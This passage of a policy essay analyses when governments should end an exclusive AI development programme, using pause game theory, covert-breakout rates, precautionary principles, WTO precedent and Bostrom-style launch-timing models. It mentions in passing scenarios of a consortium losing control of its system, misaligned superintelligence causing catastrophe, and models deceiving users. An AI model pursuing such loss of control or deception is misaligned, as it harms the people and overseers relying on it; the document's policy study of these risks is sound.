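| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, C = 10 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, C = 3 |

A consortium could change these incentives by sharing what it builds. If sharing lowered W from 1 to 0.7, the first threshold for equal states would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and even a state with a C of 1 would keep to a mutual pause.

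Progress on alignment, by contrast, could make states more likely to defect. If better methods reduced the risk from racing from 15% to 5%, the same threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. A state with a C of 2 would obey the ban while racing was very dangerous and abandon it once racing became safer, even though a 5% chance of catastrophe might be far too high for governments to open development. A consortium could therefore be hardest to hold together in the years just before development opens.

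These decisions depend on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, based partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. They acknowledge that their model covers a single decision by two states, and expect that adding more states would make a stable pause less likely. The model also leaves out inspectors and penalties, so it shows what states would want to do if nobody could catch or punish them.

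Its states also care only about their own interests. Buchanan and Keohane think moral commitment can sustain an institution after its members' interests have shifted. If they are right, legitimacy matters most to a consortium when a member is close to one of these thresholds.

### The chance of a breakout

If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds a forbidden system without being detected, the chance of at least one such breakout is about 14% over three years and 40% over ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The 5% is only an illustration. Nobody could estimate the real figure with much confidence, because it concerns breakouts that inspectors miss.

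The rate is also unlikely to stay constant if the amount of hardware needed keeps falling. If the yearly chance started at 1% and rose by one percentage point a year to 10%, the total chance over ten years would be similar, at about 43%, but the chance over the first three years would be only 6%. Governments that judged the ban by its early record would greatly overestimate its strength.

If a covert project is as dangerous as a racing state in Roussel and colleagues' model, a breakout has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 5% yearly chance of breakout would then add 0.75 percentage points (0.15 × 5%) to the yearly risk of staying closed. A covert team might be more dangerous, because it would be in a hurry and couldn't ask outsiders for help.

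### Should the exit threshold fall as enforcement weakens?

If the ban protects people less each year, governments lose less by ending it, so perhaps they should accept weaker evidence of alignment. This follows from the rule that they should open when the added risk times L is less than D, which puts the break-even confidence at 1 − r(closed) − D/L. The table assumes that L is 100 times the loss from a closed year, that 15% of breakouts end in catastrophe, and that staying closed has no other risks.

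| Yearly chance of breakout | Risk of catastrophe in a closed year | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.75% | 98.25% |
| 20% | 3% | 96% |

A higher breakout rate lowers the confidence required for opening, but that doesn't necessarily mean governments should open sooner. Whatever makes covert projects easier also makes lawful ones easier, so opening would let in more developers, including careless ones. Suppose the breakout rate rises from 5% to 20% and the risk of catastrophe after opening rises from 2% to 5%. The required confidence falls from 98.25% to 96%, but actual confidence falls from 98% to 95%. Governments should keep development closed in both cases, and the added risk of opening grows from 1.25 to 2 percentage points.

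Governments could also repair enforcement instead of lowering the threshold. If more inspectors and better chip tracking brought the breakout rate back from 20% to 5%, that would remove 2.25 percentage points of risk a year. With L at 100 times D, this reduction is worth 2.25 times the loss from a closed year, so governments could justify spending a great deal on it. Scher and colleagues suggest surprise inspections and tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips, which could verify how people use the chips with fewer visits. But enforcement gets more intrusive as the amount of hardware needed shrinks. Once a few dozen chips are enough, inspectors have to watch universities and small firms as well as large data centres. A ban that needs that much surveillance will lose support and give whoever runs it more power to abuse.

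A falling threshold would also reward cheating. A state that wanted development opened could hide chips, obstruct inspectors or leak algorithms, then argue that the ban no longer worked and that governments should accept 96% instead of 99%. Even a state that did not cheat would have less reason to help enforce the ban if failed enforcement brought opening closer. Members of the whaling commission, by contrast, kept the catch limits at zero even though Norway and Iceland hunted under their objections and Japan eventually left.

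Governments could try to lower the threshold only for decay that no member had caused, such as published advances in algorithms, and refuse to license any state they caught cheating once development opened. This would remove much of the reward for cheating, but it depends on knowing who was responsible, and an anonymous leak looks the same whether a thief or a government arranged it. The promise would also be hard to keep, because if cheating had made staying closed riskier than opening, governments that kept development closed to punish the cheat would endanger their own citizens too. They have a stronger reason to prevent decay early, while a covert project still needs thousands of chips.

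## Precautionary standards

Governments that distrust calculations like these could adopt a precautionary standard, keeping development closed until somebody showed that opening it was safe, without having to weigh everything lost by waiting. They would probably appeal to the precautionary principle, which has appeared in environmental agreements since the 1980s. But people use that name for at least three principles, including one that would let a consortium open development on modest evidence and another that might keep it closed forever.

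### Weak, strong and catastrophic-harm precaution

Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration is the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Applied to AI, this means a minister could not propose opening development on the grounds that nobody had proved it dangerous. But it sets no threshold for ending exclusive development, since the minister could still open at 60% confidence in alignment or hold out for 99.9%. It also applies to the risks of keeping development exclusive, so governments could not ignore the chance of a coup inside the consortium merely because nobody had proved that one was coming.

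Critics call the weak version trivial because, as Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* reports their complaint, no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives good reason to doubt that. Regulators often disregarded dangers such as asbestos because nobody had proved that they caused disease, and the proof often arrived too late to prevent severe damage.

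The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists endorsed this at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) summarizes it as being cautious until safety is established. If "established" means certain, exclusive development would never end, because no amount of testing can rule out every failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that reading a misconception and says that proponents have to prove safety only to some threshold. That standard is more sensible, but the strong version offers no way of choosing the threshold.

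The Statement on Superintelligence has the same problem. The blogger thezvi signed it, but in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* he doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things, since not building it has big downsides too. This is close to a cost-balancing view, even though he supports the prohibition. Dean Ball, a critic he quotes, would not have spoken out against a call never to build superintelligence. He objected to waiting "until proven safe" because he could not see how research would proceed in practice.

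Ball's worry is serious for an exclusive programme. A drug company can run trials of its own product, but outside AI developers could not lawfully build the systems they needed to test. Most of the evidence would have to come from the consortium, whose staff and shareholders might prefer to keep their monopoly. Governments that place the burden of proof on outsiders should also give them some way to meet it.

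Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle but defends a narrower one for the worst outcomes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for taking special precautions against catastrophe. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

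Poor appreciation and political delay are reasons to do the calculation properly. A government that already gave L its full weight would keep the same break-even confidence. Missing probabilities are a bigger problem because the break-even confidence can't be calculated without them. Governments might then fall back on maximin, also called Wald's rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

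| Version | What governments must do | Exit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Not treat uncertainty as an excuse for inaction | None |
| Strong | Stay closed until someone establishes safety | Depends on what "establishes" means; if certainty, never |
| Catastrophic-harm, with usable probabilities | Give the worst outcomes their full weight | The break-even confidence |
| Catastrophic-harm, without usable probabilities | Avoid the worst outcome | Stay closed while a catastrophe from opening remains credible, provided waiting is safe |

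### Gardiner's argument

Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better, even if the second has a 99% chance of paying 15. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general but considers it attractive under certain conditions.

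The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify those conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He took them from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) quotes Gardiner's opening example. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would be foolish to choose A for an extra $50.

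Applied to an exclusive programme, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that opening would cause a catastrophe.
2. Such a catastrophe is a realistic possibility.
3. It would be an unacceptable outcome.
4. Staying closed guarantees an outcome that people could accept.
5. Governments care little about what opening would add to that outcome.
6. When all of this is true, governments should choose the option with the better worst outcome.

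So governments should keep development exclusive. Gardiner does not list a guaranteed minimum as a separate condition, but Rawls's version depends on one, since his chooser can secure it by following maximin.

This argument gives no percentage threshold, but its conclusion applies only while all its premises are true. For example, if researchers learned enough about alignment to give reliable probabilities, governments would have to return to the break-even rule. They might then end exclusive development at a known risk of 0.05%, even though they had continued it while the risk was unknown.

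### Do the premises hold?

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ widely, which suggests that they are unreliable. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, argue that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to strange noises, but that this wouldn't mean the dogs know the real odds.

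Total ignorance is rare, though, and a rough range may be enough. Suppose the loss from a closed year is 0.1% of L, so governments should tolerate up to 0.1 percentage points of added risk to avoid it. If a panel can estimate only that opening would add between 1 and 20 points, governments should stay closed whichever figure is right. If the range is 0.001 to 0.05 points, they should open. They need a further rule only when the range includes 0.1, such as 0.01 to 5 points. Maximin then favours staying closed, if waiting is safe. That may well be the sensible choice, but the unreliability of probabilities supports maximin much less than it seemed to.

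Precaution may not need that premise. According to *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), a better foundation is risk avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. In the example above, a government that gave the chance of catastrophe three times its ordinary weight would tolerate about 0.03 points of added risk instead of 0.1. Enough evidence could still meet this stricter standard.

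Few people would deny that a catastrophe after opening is realistic today, or that extinction is unacceptable. Whether a catastrophe is still realistic will be harder to judge once alignment methods have improved. Gardiner says governments should consider only credible threats, and Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already requires some idea of its probability. At some point a panel would have to decide that the remaining danger was too remote to count. That decision would set the exit threshold without stating a probability, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

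The premise that governments care little about the gains is harder to accept. Gardiner thought climate change met this condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees about climate and says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Exclusivity would give up less than a total ban, since the consortium could still supply medicines and software. But even if each year of exclusivity took the equivalent of only two weeks of life from each living person, the total loss would be about 300 million years of life, which no government should treat as minor.

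The premise could instead be that no gain of this kind can outweigh extinction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition roughly this way, as saying that some outcomes are so bad that potential gains cannot compensate for them. This version is easier to defend but much more demanding, because a government that held it consistently would also have to give up any benefit, however large, to remove any credible chance of extinction from other sources. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards, each expensive to eliminate. If the society followed maximin, it might spend everything on one of them and have nothing left for ordinary disasters that were 90% likely.

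If governments relax the condition and follow maximin even when it means giving up a lot, they need a new argument. Steel points out that many decision rules agree in Gardiner's core cases because the precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to work, so those cases give little guidance when the sacrifice is large. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Those are good questions, but a government that asks them has started to weigh the benefits of precaution against the losses.

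### Is staying closed acceptable?

The premise that staying closed guarantees an acceptable outcome sounds plausible if one imagines an ordinary year under exclusivity, with people living roughly as they do now and getting some help from the consortium's systems. Most people would accept that for three years, though perhaps not for thirty.

Maximin, however, ranks options by their worst outcomes, and keeping development exclusive does not rule out disaster. The consortium could lose control of its own system, a covert project could build a dangerous one, or someone could use the monopoly to seize permanent power.

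Someone defending the argument could reply that these disasters are far less likely than a catastrophe after opening. That may be true, but the argument began from the premise that nobody could estimate such probabilities. The best way to fix the reply is to say that people can sometimes tell which of two options is riskier without being able to put a figure on either, as a doctor might with two operations. But a government that reasons like this is comparing the two risks rather than choosing the option with the better worst case.

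Gardiner's conditions support a complete halt more strongly than they support letting one organisation continue. Life under a well-enforced halt comes closer to a guaranteed minimum because nobody would have superintelligence, though covert projects would remain a danger. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, concede that bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies and that theirs would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

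### When precaution forbids both choices

The main objection to strong precaution is that it can forbid every option. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, made this case against environmental rules. Regulation creates its own risks, he argued, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids both regulating and not regulating.

A precautionary rule might forbid governments from choosing any option if there is a credible argument that it could cause a permanent catastrophe. Opening development would break this rule, because a careless developer might lose control of a superintelligence. Keeping development exclusive would also break it, because the consortium's leaders could use their well-aligned systems to seize power permanently. Governments have to do one or the other, so they could not follow the rule.

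One of several replies in the legal literature, from the economist Alan Randall, is that precaution concerns severe dangers and that the harms from acting and from not acting are seldom equal. This is a fair answer when a regulator is comparing a toxic chemical with a modest rise in prices, but it doesn't help when the risks are extinction on one side and permanent tyranny on the other.

Steel rejects other replies as inadequate. Some philosophers would apply the principle only to dangers supported by a fixed minimum of evidence, but it still contradicts itself whenever the precaution's own dangers reach that minimum. Another reply, from Per Sandin, is to consider only the danger that is salient in the context. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, that danger is infection, so the risk of resistant bacteria doesn't count. Steel sees no justification for leaving a plausible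 and significant harm out of a decision. A consortium would make this mistake if it decided whether to open development solely on a panel's answer about alignment.

Others argue that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that regulating is itself an action. Governments that shut down other people's data centres to protect a monopoly can't treat the abuse of that monopoly as something they merely failed to prevent.

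Maximin avoids the paralysis, because one option's worst outcome is usually better than the other's, but it can lead to terrible choices. If tyranny is even slightly better than extinction, maximin ranks staying closed above opening, even if staying closed carries a 20% chance of tyranny and opening carries a 0.01% chance of extinction. And if the consortium could also cause extinction by accident, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally.

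### Steel's reply

Steel thinks precaution can escape the contradiction if it is proportionate, which he defines as being both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it does not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

For Steel, a version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a kind of harm, a level of knowledge about it, and a recommended precaution. Governments would first choose a safety target and define harm as a failure to meet it. They would then look for the least demanding level of evidence that would justify acting against the danger without also justifying action against the precaution. Steel adds that uncertainty must not become a reason for endless delay. If no version recommends a precaution consistently, the principle can't justify it.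 He suggests that a pre-emptive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, might be one such precaution.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives a very lax evidence level as one of its two examples. That level is met if nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that the technology doesn't cause the harm. If the harm is any permanent catastrophe, it counts against both opening development and keeping it exclusive, so it fails the consistency test.

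A more demanding level requires precedents indicating that the technology causes the harm. History contains many coups and dictatorships but no AI takeover, so governments that required historical precedents might rule out exclusivity as a precaution and allow opening. If they required laboratory evidence, they might do the reverse, because researchers can test whether a model deceives its users but can't run an experiment on whether a consortium's leaders would seize power. The vote could therefore depend on which kind of evidence governments require, and Steel's consistency test doesn't settle which kind to prefer.

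Governments could avoid this by stating the level as a probability, but the standard then amounts to choosing the option with the lower total risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe before the next review is 2% if they open and 1.9% if they don't. A rule that forbids any option above 1% forbids both. If governments raise the limit until it allows one of them, they stop at 1.9% and stay closed. If the figures were reversed, the same rule would lead them to open at once.

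The cost of waiting doesn't affect that choice, because Steel's efficiency test compares only precautions that have already passed the consistency test. If the closed period costs 0.25% of L, governments that balance costs should open, since opening adds only 0.1 points of risk. The probability version of Steel's standard would still require them to stay closed. Many people would find that reasonable when the gap in risk is two points, but it is much harder to defend at 0.1 points, especially if nobody can measure the risks that precisely.

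Steel's reply thus keeps precaution from contradicting itself, but it doesn't justify a presumption in favour of staying closed. It does imply that if governments ban outside developers because of credible but unproven dangers, they should judge the consortium's own dangers by the same level of evidence. A consortium that failed this test could try to pass it by dividing control of its models among several governments or halting its riskiest research. If it still couldn't pass, governments would need another precaution, such as a full halt or allowing a few closely inspected developers.

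### Precaution as a purchase of time

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's hope that one principle could capture our intuitions about precaution. It suggests that a handful of practices from navigation, taken together, do this better. A captain in fog, for example, slows down and keeps checking the ship's position. Governments could likewise use exclusive development to go slowly while they gather evidence about whether AI is aligned.

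*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) compares this kind of precaution with buying an option. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) compares it with buying land that contains gold too expensive to mine today. The purchase makes sense because the cost of mining might fall.

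For a consortium, waiting a year before opening means a loss of D, and the benefit depends on how much governments learn in that time. Suppose they are 95% sure that opening is safe, a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a closed year, and waiting is otherwise riskless. Opening now then has an expected loss of 5D. Suppose also that they will open next year unless research shows that opening is unsafe. If the research is certain to reveal the truth, waiting avoids the full 5D. If it has a 10% chance of doing so, waiting avoids only 0.5D, which is less than the D lost by staying closed. They break even at a 20% chance, and if nobody does the research, they lose D without any benefit.

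Sunstein also points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. If a company delays an oil project by five years, nobody can use that oil during those years. People who die during a closed year lose far more, so governments shouldn't describe waiting as the reversible choice without also acknowledging these losses.

### Article 5.7

International trade law already allows this kind of temporary precaution. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, members need sufficient scientific evidence to maintain import rules meant to protect human, animal or plant health. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures. *Dispute Settlement*, a training course from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, divides this exception into four requirements, and each has a rough equivalent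 for a consortium.

| Article 5.7 | Equivalent under exclusivity |
|---|---|
| The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient | Researchers can't yet tell whether opening is safe |
| The measure rests on the pertinent information available | Governments cite known failures and test results, as well as theoretical dangers |
| The member seeks the additional information it needs | The consortium funds research that could answer the question |
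| The member reviews the measure within a reasonable period | Governments reconsider exclusivity on a schedule and give reasons |

This rule doesn't supply an exit threshold either. Its advantage is that governments can't use their own ignorance to justify a restriction while doing nothing to reduce that ignorance. Under a related rule in Article 5.6, measures may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve the protection a member has chosen. By analogy, a consortium would have to explain why a narrower ban wouldn't be enough.

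The analogy has a serious weakness. Trade law requires members to have evidence to keep a restriction, except under Article 5.7, whereas an exclusive programme would start by making outside development unlawful until governments decided otherwise. If governments copied the trade rule exactly, exclusivity might lapse because the consortium had neglected its research. That penalty would endanger everybody. A better one would be to suspend the consortium's work on more capable systems, or to give the alignment budget to somebody else.

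Trade lawyers face a similar problem. Lang (2008) noted that it was not entirely clear what happens if a member adopts a provisional measure and then fails to seek more evidence or carry out the review. The agreement also doesn't define a "reasonable period" in years. A consortium's treaty would have to settle both points in advance, since members who benefited from delay would have little reason to settle them later.

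### Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina took the European Communities (now the EU) to the WTO over genetically modified products. According to the American Society of International Law's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, Europe had approved none for marketing or release between October 1998 and May 2003. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the moratorium as a political decision by member states to stop approvals until they agreed on a more rigorous system.

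The WTO panel reported in September 2006 that Europe had a moratorium on biotech approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the US trade representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. Europe had denied that any moratorium existed, and no law had created one. A case summary from InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, explains that five member states, the European Commission, or both had held up approvals by acting or failing to act, and that this affected every application pending in August 2003.

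The panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delays", breaking Article 8 of the agreement and the first clause of Annex C(1)(a), which require members to complete their approval procedures without undue delay. The finding was procedural. The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to postpone final approvals, and Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* notes that it did not count as a health measure in its own right. According to a trade-press report reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale, the panel also declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle because it could decide the case without doing so.

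A consortium could end up in the same position. Its treaty might provide for a decision at every review, while a few members kept asking for one more study or a better licensing system. Some requests would be justified, but the treaty could require those members to say what they were waiting for and when they expected it. If they missed the date without a good explanation, an independent tribunal could find undue delay.

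Such a finding should require governments to decide whether to open development, but not require them to open it. A tribunal of lawyers would be poorly qualified to judge whether superintelligence was safe, and a mistaken order to open could be fatal. The remedy would therefore help against members who avoided a vote, but not against members who voted every three years to demand 99.99999% confidence.

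A tribunal would also have to work faster than the WTO, whose panel reported three years after the period it had examined. European authorities had already resumed approvals by then. Under a treaty with reviews every three years, a complaint that took as long would still be unresolved when governments next voted.

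## Cost-balancing standards

Under a cost-balancing standard, governments open development once the expected losses from waiting exceed the expected losses from opening. They have to count everything people lose by waiting, and they may have to open while considerable danger remains. How much danger they should accept depends on how quickly waiting reduces it. Bostrom gives the most detailed analysis of this in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, where he counts only the interests of people alive today.

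### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, better medicine raises that to about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

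This figure is so high mostly because of the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The figure also assumes that governments get only one chance to decide. A patient might accept an operation with a 90% risk of death if the alternative were certain death, but not if surgeons were likely to be much better in two years.

### The best date to launch

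In Bostrom's timing model, governments can wait while research makes a launch safer. The model uses four quantities:

- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- P is the probability that launching at a given time would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which research reduces P. If P falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so a yearly fall of 20% gives an r of about 0.22.

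If the launch happens after t years, people alive today can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P)/m1

more years. The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Governments should wait as long as waiting raises E. Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling the common factor gives

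r × P = m0 × (1 − P) − m1.

The left side is how fast the risk is falling. The right side is the rate at which people die who would have survived a launch, less a small allowance for the life that everybody else enjoys while waiting. This is the familiar comparison between added risk and the loss from delay, with deaths as the only loss. Solving for P gives the risk at which governments should stop waiting:

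P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

| Yearly fall in risk | r | Risk tolerated at launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97% | None |
| 1% | 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 5% | 0.05 | 32% | 9 years |
| 20% | 0.22 | 10% | 7 years |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3% | 4 years |

Faster progress on safety makes the standard stricter because each year of waiting removes more risk. Suppose the risk has come down to 10%. If it is falling by 5% a year, waiting another year removes half a percentage point, but about 2% of people die who would have survived if the AI had been launched, so waiting isn't worth it. If the risk is falling by 50% a year, another year removes five points, so governments should wait. They also reach the stricter standard sooner because the risk falls so quickly.

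If progress is slow, people alive today lose most of the benefit under a very strict standard. A risk of 50% that shrinks by 5% a year takes about 76 years to fall to 1%. By then, 85% of today's population would have died in the model. The average life expectancy of people alive today would be about 240 years, compared with 774 if governments launched when the risk reached 32%.

Bostrom doubts that progress would be so steady. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research, so he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, followed by diminishing returns. In his versions of the model with these phases, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing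 for between a few months and a few years.

### Discounting, risk aversion and priority

The tolerated risk also depends on how people value their future years. The first three rows of this table follow from Bostrom's formulas. The last two apply the basic formula to people with fewer or more years left to live.

| Version of the model | Risk falls 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
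| Basic | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 3% discount rate | 23% | 9% | 3% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| Someone with 10 years left | 66% | 31% | 13% |
| Someone with 60 years left | 23% | 7% | 2% |

A discount rate, ρ, makes a year of life count for less the further away it is. Adding it to the denominator lowers the tolerated risk to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r). People should be more careful because centuries of extra life lose most of their value, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly all of its weight. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, impatient people want it sooner, and discounting can raise the tolerated risk. When life becomes twice as good and the risk falls by 5% a year, a 3% discount rate raises the tolerated risk from 32% to 37%. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the tolerated risk at that discount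 rate would be only 52%, because people would still want to improve their chances of reaching it.

People don't always discount the future at a steady rate. Someone may repeatedly resolve to swim and then refuse to get into the cold water. Bostrom worries that a launch could be put off in the same way, especially if an international body had broad discretion over the date. Those in charge might always be healthy people who could safely wait a little longer. Agreeing on a tolerated risk in advance would make repeated delay harder, since anyone who wanted to postpone a launch would have to explain why the agreed figure was wrong.

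Most people are also averse to gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin to decide whether to die now or double their remaining years. Bostrom represents this by counting each extra year as worth a little less than the one before, at a rate taken from studies in health economics. In the now-or-never choice, his middle setting lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. In the timing model, it lengthens the wait but lowers the risk at launch only modestly.

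Giving priority to the worst-off generally favors launching at a higher risk, since the old and sick have the least time to wait. If the risk falls by 20% a year, someone with ten years left should accept a 31% risk, and a government that gave such people extra weight would launch at a risk above the 10% that suits the average person.

### When the choice is whether to open

Governments can't use any of these figures as a threshold for ending exclusivity, because the figures concern when to launch superintelligence. In the model, nobody benefits from superintelligence before the launch. But under exclusivity, the consortium might have launched its own system years before governments voted on opening development to others.

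In the adapted formula, m0 is the death rate with the consortium's medicine and m1 is the death rate after opening. Suppose that opening would lower the death rate by a tenth, from 2.5% to 2.25%, and that the risk from opening is falling by 20% a year. The tolerated risk is then 0.0025/(0.025 + 0.223), or about 1%, a tenth of what it was for a launch. If the consortium had already given everybody 1,400 years of life and outsiders couldn't improve on that, medicine wouldn't justify any added risk.

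In the model, a launch is also a single event, after which the danger is over. Opening would let in new developers every year, any of whom might cause a catastrophe. If opening went well at first but left a continuing risk of 0.1% a year, the 1,400 years would shrink to about 580.

The rate of safety progress, r, would also measure something different, because opening becomes safer both as alignment improves and as governments get better at licensing developers and stopping misuse. Governments get little practice at either while other developers are banned. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. In that case r could be negative, meaning that opening would become more dangerous with each year of waiting. Governments that ever meant to open should then do so at once.

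Staying closed is also dangerous, which raises the risk governments should accept from opening. A yearly chance of catastrophe under exclusivity acts as an extra death rate, so governments should add it to m0. Suppose everyone already had 1,400 years ahead of them, but covert projects created a 0.75% risk of catastrophe in each closed year, as in the earlier example of a breakout. If opening removed that danger, and the risk from opening was falling by 20% a year, governments should open when the risk from opening reached about 3%, and the danger of exclusivity would be their only reason to do so.

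### Binder's model of extinction risk

Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites as earlier work on timing, counts only dangers of that kind. Its sole aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and ends up with an aligned superintelligence. Waiting exposes humanity to other causes of extinction, such as engineered diseases, at a yearly rate δ. Launching exposes it to misaligned AI. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing by a fraction δ each year. If the risk of a launch falls at a rate r, this happens when that risk is

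δ/(δ + r).

This is Bostrom's formula with the extinction rate in place of the death rate, and with no deaths counted after success. If δ is 0.1% and r is 10%, governments should tolerate a risk of about 1%. With the same r, Bostrom's basic formula gives 19%. Binder's figure is much lower because his model doesn't count ordinary deaths, which humanity survives.

Binder also noticed that a government may fear its own destruction more than humanity's. If it expected a 1% chance of its own destruction each year, the formula would have it accept a launch risk of up to about 9%. If alignment research then cut the launch risk from 12% to 5%, the government would launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Sharing alignment research could therefore make the world more dangerous for a time.

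### Jones on growth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones examines how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). The answer depends on a number, γ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, no matter how much people consume.

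The table gives the highest acceptable risk. Without AI, Jones assumes, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, unlimited wealth justifies hardly more extinction risk than rapid growth does, since people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. A lower death rate justifies far more risk. Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", so the benefit of living longer doesn't shrink as people get richer.

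This matters for an exclusive programme because the consortium could share medicine more easily than it could reproduce a whole competitive economy. If it shared medicine, ending exclusive development would mainly make people richer, so the second column would apply. The acceptable risk would then be below 5% at a γ of 2 or 3, and lower still if the consortium had already produced some of the growth.

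### A precedent in drug approval

Drug regulators also have to balance the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work and has side effects against the risk of rejecting one that works. By convention, American drug trials limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit would do patients the least expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the conventional limit was far too strict. It was too lax for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly and had a best limit between 1.2% and 1.5%.

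An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's working paper of the same name (2015), rates the harms on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. The harm from a useless drug's side effects is 0.07 for every disease. The harm from missing an effective drug depends on the disease's severity and comes from national data on deaths and disability. These two harms are L and D under other names, so the last column of the table is L/(L + D).

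| Disease | Severity | Best limit on false approvals | Break-even confidence that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 21% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

A patient with pancreatic cancer should thus get a drug that has a one in ten chance of working. Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the conventional 2.5% and found that it would suit a rare disease with a severity of 0.04 or less. Anyone who defends the convention for pancreatic cancer has to explain why patients should be treated as if their disease were that mild.

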